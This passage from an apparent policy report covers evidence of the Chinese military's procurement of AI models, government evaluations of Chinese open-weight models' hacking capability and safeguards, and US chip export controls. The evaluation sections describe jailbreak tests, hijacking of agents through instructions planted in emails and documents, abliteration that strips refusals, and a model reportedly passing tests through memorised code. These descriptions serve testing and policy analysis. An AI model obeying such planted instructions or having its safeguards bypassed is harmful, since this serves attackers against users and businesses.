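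Haver traced a different tender through to its bidding results. In November 2024 a buyer that was probably part of the PLA asked for a generative AI system to detect early signs of infectious disease from online data. The results came out in December, with a Beijing company, Zhongke Wenge, in first place. A purchase is therefore likely, but the results don't show whether the system worked. Probasco and colleagues quote a request with almost identical wording, which is probably the same tender. Studies that draw on the same procurement records can easily repeat each other's evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

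### Llama and DeepSeek

The PLA's use of an American model first drew wide attention because of a research paper from June 2024. Researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described how they had adapted Llama 13B, a small model that the American company Meta released in 2023, for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news and social media. They claimed that their version could also support planning, training and command decisions, but acknowledged that existing language models produced too much false information to be suitable for this work without modification. The paper establishes that PLA researchers had built something with Llama, but not that any intelligence unit used it.

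Haver searched more widely, through PLA newspapers, academic papers, patents, procurement records and company claims. Hundreds of the procurement records probably referred to generative AI. Only three looked like attempts to obtain it for intelligence work, and another fifteen were plausible but unconfirmed. The count is low partly because Chinese officials often write "large model" for many kinds of AI, and Haver counted a case only if other details confirmed that the model generated text or images.

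By late May 2025 Haver had also found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records. The earliest records dated from February 2025 and most from March to May. Some references came from the same document, so there were fewer purchases than references. Haver judged that the PLA had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek rapidly and was "likely" using it for intelligence. The judgement about intelligence use relies heavily on TRS's statement that it had supplied the PLA with an intelligence model built on DeepSeek.

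According to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), the South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek in a range of non-combat roles and was investigating whether it could help in combat. An engineer who had worked on two of China's fighter jets said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Neither account suggests that the model was choosing targets.

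The engineer's remark appears in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The study found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny fraction of the PLA's purchasing, since its procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. The study describes adoption as "nascent" and reports that PLA experts disagreed about the model's value.

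Some of those experts thought that R1 was too large for small drones and that V3, which they called more compact, sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. But the full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the experts either were comparing a smaller variant or had misunderstood the models. Either way, outsiders should be careful about repeating technical claims from military journals.

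Reuters, which received Jamestown's findings early, found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not respond to its questions. Reuters' count does not contradict Jamestown's dozens or Haver's 150, since Haver counted references and each group had access to different records.

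Headlines about this reporting overstated the evidence. The Decoder's *China's military uses domestic AI models like Deepseek and Alibaba's Qwen* described these models as already in use for autonomous weapons, but it cited research papers, patents and procurement documents, which mostly record what the PLA hoped to build or buy.

### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

Models from Chinese developers other than DeepSeek have also attracted military interest. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI. Its Annex A concerns Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for military cyber operations.

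The public annex takes up less than a page. A classified annex follows and may contain more about Zhipu, but outsiders cannot assess it. The companies that gave the committees documents and briefings included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies know how American businesses use Chinese models but are unlikely to know what the PLA buys, so the committees' evidence on PLA purchases presumably came from public research or from the classified briefings they received.

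Haver's study offers independent evidence that Chinese defence organisations build on Zhipu's work. In October 2024 a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms company, applied for a patent on a military language model based on ChatGLM, a family of open models from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. The inventors proposed training it on intercepted signals, agents' reports, satellite imagery, technical data on weapons and public sources, so that it could help at every stage of intelligence work. The patent was granted in May 2025. DataExa, which sells intelligence software to the PLA, also appears to have used ChatGLM for the chatbot in its military model, judging by its promotional video.

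DataExa has reportedly also worked for the Strategic Support Force, which handled the PLA's cyber operations until China dissolved it in 2024 and created the Cyberspace Force. This links a Zhipu model to the Cyberspace Force indirectly, through a contractor and the force's predecessor.

None of this shows that Zhipu itself helped, because a PLA unit or contractor can download ChatGLM as easily as a student can. The case would be much stronger if an award notice named Zhipu as a supplier, or if its engineers had adapted a model for a military customer. Such work could also make the company a military end user under section 744.21. Publishing a model that soldiers later download is a weaker basis for that label.

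Zhipu has rejected similar accusations before. In January 2025 BIS added the company to the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods. BIS said Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Researchers have no comparable store of published tenders for the other three states, but for Russia they have wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a Chinese-made minicomputer and an American Nvidia processor. Russia was using it at the front, so the wreckage is evidence of use in the field, which the studies of PLA tenders cannot provide.

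Captured equipment also has weaknesses as evidence. Investigators can identify a drone's processor much more easily than they can establish how often the drone picked a target without human help, or how often it picked the right one. A drone that hits its target usually destroys itself, so those that survive may be the ones that failed. Ukraine also has a reason to publicise foreign parts, because it wants tighter sanctions on Russia's suppliers. Still, other experts can examine the parts, unlike a chat log that only one AI company holds. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic caught writing software for attack drones were at an earlier stage, since they had loaded code onto circuit boards but Anthropic did not report any use in combat.

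Public evidence on North Korea is much more limited. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI. Photographs of such a test can show that a drone exists and flies, but not what software guides it, and the government has reason to exaggerate because it wants to impress its enemies.

Iran's armed forces make similar claims. Iranian state media said in 2023 that the Abu Mahdi, an anti-ship cruise missile, used AI. That could mean anything from ordinary route-planning software to a system that recognises ships by itself. The case of the user who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces is more concrete evidence of Iranian interest, but it concerns preparing an attack, and Anthropic could not see whether any military unit used the handbooks.

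## How government testers measure foreign models

Outsiders can seldom see which AI models a foreign military uses, but they can find out what many of those models can do. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a government laboratory can download them as easily as a PLA unit can. In the United States, CAISI does this testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, runs similar tests.

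Both bodies often express their findings as a capability lag, which is how long a given rival group takes to match a capability after it appears in the leading models. Published estimates for 2026 range from about three to nine months.

### Testing GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) gives enough detail to follow the work from start to finish.

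CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It avoided Zhipu's online service, where extra filters could change the results, especially on safeguards, and where the company could read CAISI's unpublished test questions. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Zhipu appears to serve that version to its customers.

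A mistake in setting up a large model can make it look weaker than it is. To rule this out, CAISI repeated two tests that Zhipu had already reported, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and reproduced the company's scores. It also followed Zhipu's recommended settings. Even leaving out a prompt that Zhipu supplies for mathematics problems lowered GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10%.

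CAISI measured the models' capabilities on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. For the longer tasks, it ran each model as an agent, inside a program that let the model issue commands, read the results and try again within a fixed budget.

The mathematics tests no longer separate strong models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of them and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the answers.

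The most revealing hacking test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to write the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen "flags" mark its progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available flags the model captures.

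GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the benchmark, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The benchmark gives partial credit, so GLM-5.2's score does not mean that it took control of V8 in a fifth of its attempts. The ranking of the best models also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%.

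For all these capability tests, CAISI ran the three American models without the outer filters that their developers add for the public, so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do. It kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models, including GLM-5.2.

CAISI switched the filters back on to compare safeguards. It sent each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing attacks with no stated malicious aim, so an attacker who doesn't reveal the purpose would face few refusals.

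GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but didn't check their accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon. CAISI describes all its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the results leave out abliteration, which is the editing of a model's weights to remove refusals.

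The last tests covered hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in something it reads, such as its user's email. CAISI built a simulated office, planted such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and counted how often each agent carried out the attacker's task. None of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that keeps generating new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American ones. These results matter most to businesses that might adopt the model, although an army would also want an agent that its enemy could not redirect.

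### One score from many tests

CAISI uses item response theory, a method used to design exams for people, to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. Averaging the percentages would be misleading because some tests are much harder than others and not every model takes every test.

If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the method assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

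A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chances improve as its ability rises above that. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. For GLM-5.2's overall score, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used this method to estimate that it would solve 32% of the full set.

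Only the differences between these numbers are meaningful, so testers can choose their own units. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If two models are d points apart, the ratio of their odds is 10^(d/400).

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, a success rate of about 91%. A 200-point gain multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, to about 3.16 to 1, which is a success rate of 76%. The same gain changes the percentage less on tasks that are very hard or very easy. Gaining 400 points takes a model from 1% to only about 9%, or from 90% to about 99%.

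The simple version of the method that CAISI uses gives each model a single ability score and treats every task as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking could therefore get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. CAISI reduces this problem by calculating a separate score for cyber tasks.

### From points to months

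CAISI estimates how far a foreign model lags by finding an American model with a similar score and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. CAISI also draws a trend line for each country through the models that set a new national record, and compares the two lines to see how far one country usually trails the other.

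In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, for example, CAISI scored the model at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. By the formula above, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI reported a lag of eight months.

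These figures also show roughly how precise the estimate of the lag is. If the best American models climbed from about 800 points to 1,260 in eight months, they gained nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of tests made a much bigger difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from picking those on which V4 Pro did badly.

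The eight-month lag is the age of the American model that V4 Pro matched. DeepSeek might need more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5.

### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the British tests

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered three from DeepSeek. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. GLM-5.2's performance nine months later suggests that Chinese developers can quickly improve resistance to hijacking, though that evaluation used different tests and GLM-5.2 comes from a different company.

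Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI answers to him, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it favours American companies. UK AISI has no stake in American prestige, and its results on cyber tasks are very close to CAISI's.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by UK AISI in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that usually need more than ten years' experience in security. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. An attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

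UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In internal tests, it had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The table compares the two institutes' findings for the same two Chinese models.

| Model | Tester | Type of test | American comparison | Lag |
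|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | Similar to GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
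| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Compared with American models, both models did worse on the simulated network than on short tasks. Long attacks require a model to follow a plan over many steps, and UK AISI could not tell whether the Chinese models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lacked persistence. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

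The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone using a weaker model can spend the savings on more attempts.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation has a deliberately built path for the attacker, no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. On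 a real network, failed attempts might well alert the victim before one succeeded.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, and the institutes did not explain the difference. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code, while the best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not use these results to estimate how far Kimi K3 lags behind American models. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited them to a few tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score, which was based on ExploitBench alone, had a wide margin of error.

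### GLM-5.3

The most capable American models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to repeating it within weeks. The company announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

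CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted this assessment twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which reported Anthropic's own tests. In those tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete ExploitBench attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be chance. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time.

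Anthropic competes with Zhipu and argues for controlled access to models like its own, so it benefits if people see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as able as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned these into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

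The security company Irregular was less impressed with GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of the company's 13 attack scenarios, and remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A score that depends on memory overstates a model's ability to attack something new, but remembered code is still useful against the many computers whose owners have not installed old security fixes.

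In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. CAISI estimated that the same model was four months behind.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while Epoch AI, using its general index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data.

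Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and that a poor hosting service can make a model perform badly, making the gap look larger than it is. CAISI guards against this by running models on its own servers.

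The choice of tests also affects whether the gap seems to be growing. CAISI's May 2026 chart showed American models pulling away. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* countered that Artificial Analysis's benchmark index showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. But CAISI later estimated a shorter gap for GLM-5.3 than Epoch AI did, which is hard to explain if CAISI was simply exaggerating the American lead.

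Release dates are another source of disagreement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. If GLM-5.3 matches it, the lag is about four months from that announcement to Zhipu's, or two weeks longer if measured to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. A tester who includes only models on general release would have to compare GLM-5.3 with a model other than Mythos Preview. CAISI's DeepSeek chart in May covered only publicly released models, while its July report on GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview. Nobody outside the companies can date the models that American and Chinese developers keep to themselves, so the real gap between the countries' best models could be longer or shorter than any of these figures.

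CAISI's capability scores compare GLM-5.2 with American models whose outer filters are switched off. This is the right way to compare the technology, but a foreign hacker with an ordinary account gets the filtered versions of the American models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A Chinese model several months behind may therefore be more useful to that hacker than an American one that refuses to help.

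Estimates of how far Chinese models lag also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag at three to six months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it might grow to nine. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of the change came about because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

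### Capability and military use

None of these evaluations shows that a foreign military uses the model. CAISI tests GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with its own software and budget. To get the same results, a PLA unit would need enough chips to run the model and people who could build it into a working system.

The benchmarks also cover only some forms of weaponisation. The hacking tests correspond closely to cyber operations, but no benchmark in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tests whether a model can pick out a vehicle in a drone's camera image, search intercepted messages or run a network of fake journalists. The overall lag depends partly on mathematics contests and science questions, so it is a poor guide to how well a model would do any of those tasks.

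A low score does not show that a military is avoiding a model. Much intelligence work needs only competent translation or summarising, and a model that runs on an army's own machines may be more useful to it than a more capable one hosted in the United States. PLA units were asking for DeepSeek's models in the spring of 2025, months before CAISI published its finding that the models lagged behind American ones.

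## Export controls on chips and computing power

A PLA unit needs AI chips to run a downloaded model such as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu needed many more to train it. Governments can control chips more easily than software because chips have to be physically shipped, training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China.

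BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the original rule, justifies the controls on military grounds. BIS wrote that advanced chips train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also wrote that China wanted to use such models to surpass American and allied forces.

Unlike section 744.21, the chip rules apply to all buyers, including civilian ones, because a model that a civilian company trains may end up with an army, as DeepSeek's apparently did. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. There are 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

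### How BIS measures a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same TPP either way, and if the results differ, BIS uses the highest.

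BIS also divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres to get its performance density. A chip made for data centres falls under the controls if it meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

For chips made for other purposes, such as gaming, only the 4,800 limit applies.

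Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and its H200 performs 1,979 trillion, so

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Both chips have an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H200. The H200 exceeds three times the 4,800 limit. The H20 falls just outside all three tests because Nvidia developed it in response to the ban on its faster chips, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports.

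Nvidia had earlier modified a chip to comply with the 2022 rule, which also tested how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. It slowed that connection on its H100 to make the H800. Nvidia sold the H800 freely in China for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The 2023 rule replaced the connection test with a performance density test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, and this brought the H800 under export controls.

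TPP also leaves out the speed of a chip's memory. A chip running a language model has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory, so a chip with modest TPP and fast memory can still run models well. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory speed.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide, with lighter rules for 18 favoured countries and quotas for many others, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It also added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

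The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and deleted entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

The administration changed its policy on sales to China more than once. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, even though the chip was under the TPP limits, and allowed it again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, objected that the H20 was better than anything Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make. He proposed that BIS set its limit just above the best chip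 China could mass-produce.

In December President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The government collects this as a tariff when licensed chips enter the United States for required laboratory tests (Covington, 2026).

### What Nvidia may sell to China now

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just within the limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the presumption of refusal still applies to it.

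Some of the conditions protect American customers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, exports must not delay any American order, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Other conditions concern security. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The sale must not break the rules on military users, and the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who log in remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.

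The security conditions are much harder to check than the commercial ones, because laboratory tests can show a chip's speed but not who will be using it in Shenzhen two years later. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the policy unenforceable. It also pointed out that, because Chinese companies are not allowed to install these chips in their data centres abroad, all the chips would be available inside China for training models and other sensitive work.

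The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew the listing and restored it in June, after the approvals, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports. Tencent's approval for 150,000 chips suggests that the department did not treat a listing as disqualifying, though a listing does not show that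 a company would give the army its chips.

Many of the approved chips never reached a Chinese data centre. By mid-May Nvidia had delivered no H200s, partly because Beijing had advised companies against buying them, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of Chinese sales of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These two figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all those chips in that quarter, they would have cost only about $4,000 each, a fraction of the usual price.

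Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and did not explain why. BIS can still license H200 sales, but Nvidia is not currently selling any there. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block individual licences, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported.

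### Smuggling and overseas subsidiaries

Chinese companies also get chips that BIS has not licensed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, that is around a million chips. The estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's own data, which outsiders cannot check.

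Known smuggling cases account for only a small part of that total. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on AI risk. That would be about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Resale through third countries is harder to prove. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. It denies allegations that it diverted chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments to catch diversion. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, which is well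 above the limit for sale to China, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

Pressure on the countries that chips pass through on their way to China seems to help enforce the controls. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

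Other chips went to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The 2023 rule had required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but sellers were less sure of the rules after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A chip industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have been exported this way (investingLive, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence, according to Holland & Knight lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). Its guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had already installed.

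### Renting chips abroad

Renting has been a bigger source of restricted computing power than smuggling, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

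This was legal, because BIS had advised that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to the customer and so exports nothing. Under an interim rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026, anyone supplying restricted chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company from China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832. The rule applies worldwide and covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

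The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

BIS counts the computing power at one data centre, or at several that share work. Training a large model takes many connected chips, so the limit should cover it. But a company that only wanted to run a finished model could apparently rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. The data centre's operator also has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, which a shell company can obscure.

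The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient.

SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December. It expects Chinese developers to train their models in China and run them on servers abroad.

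### Chinese chips

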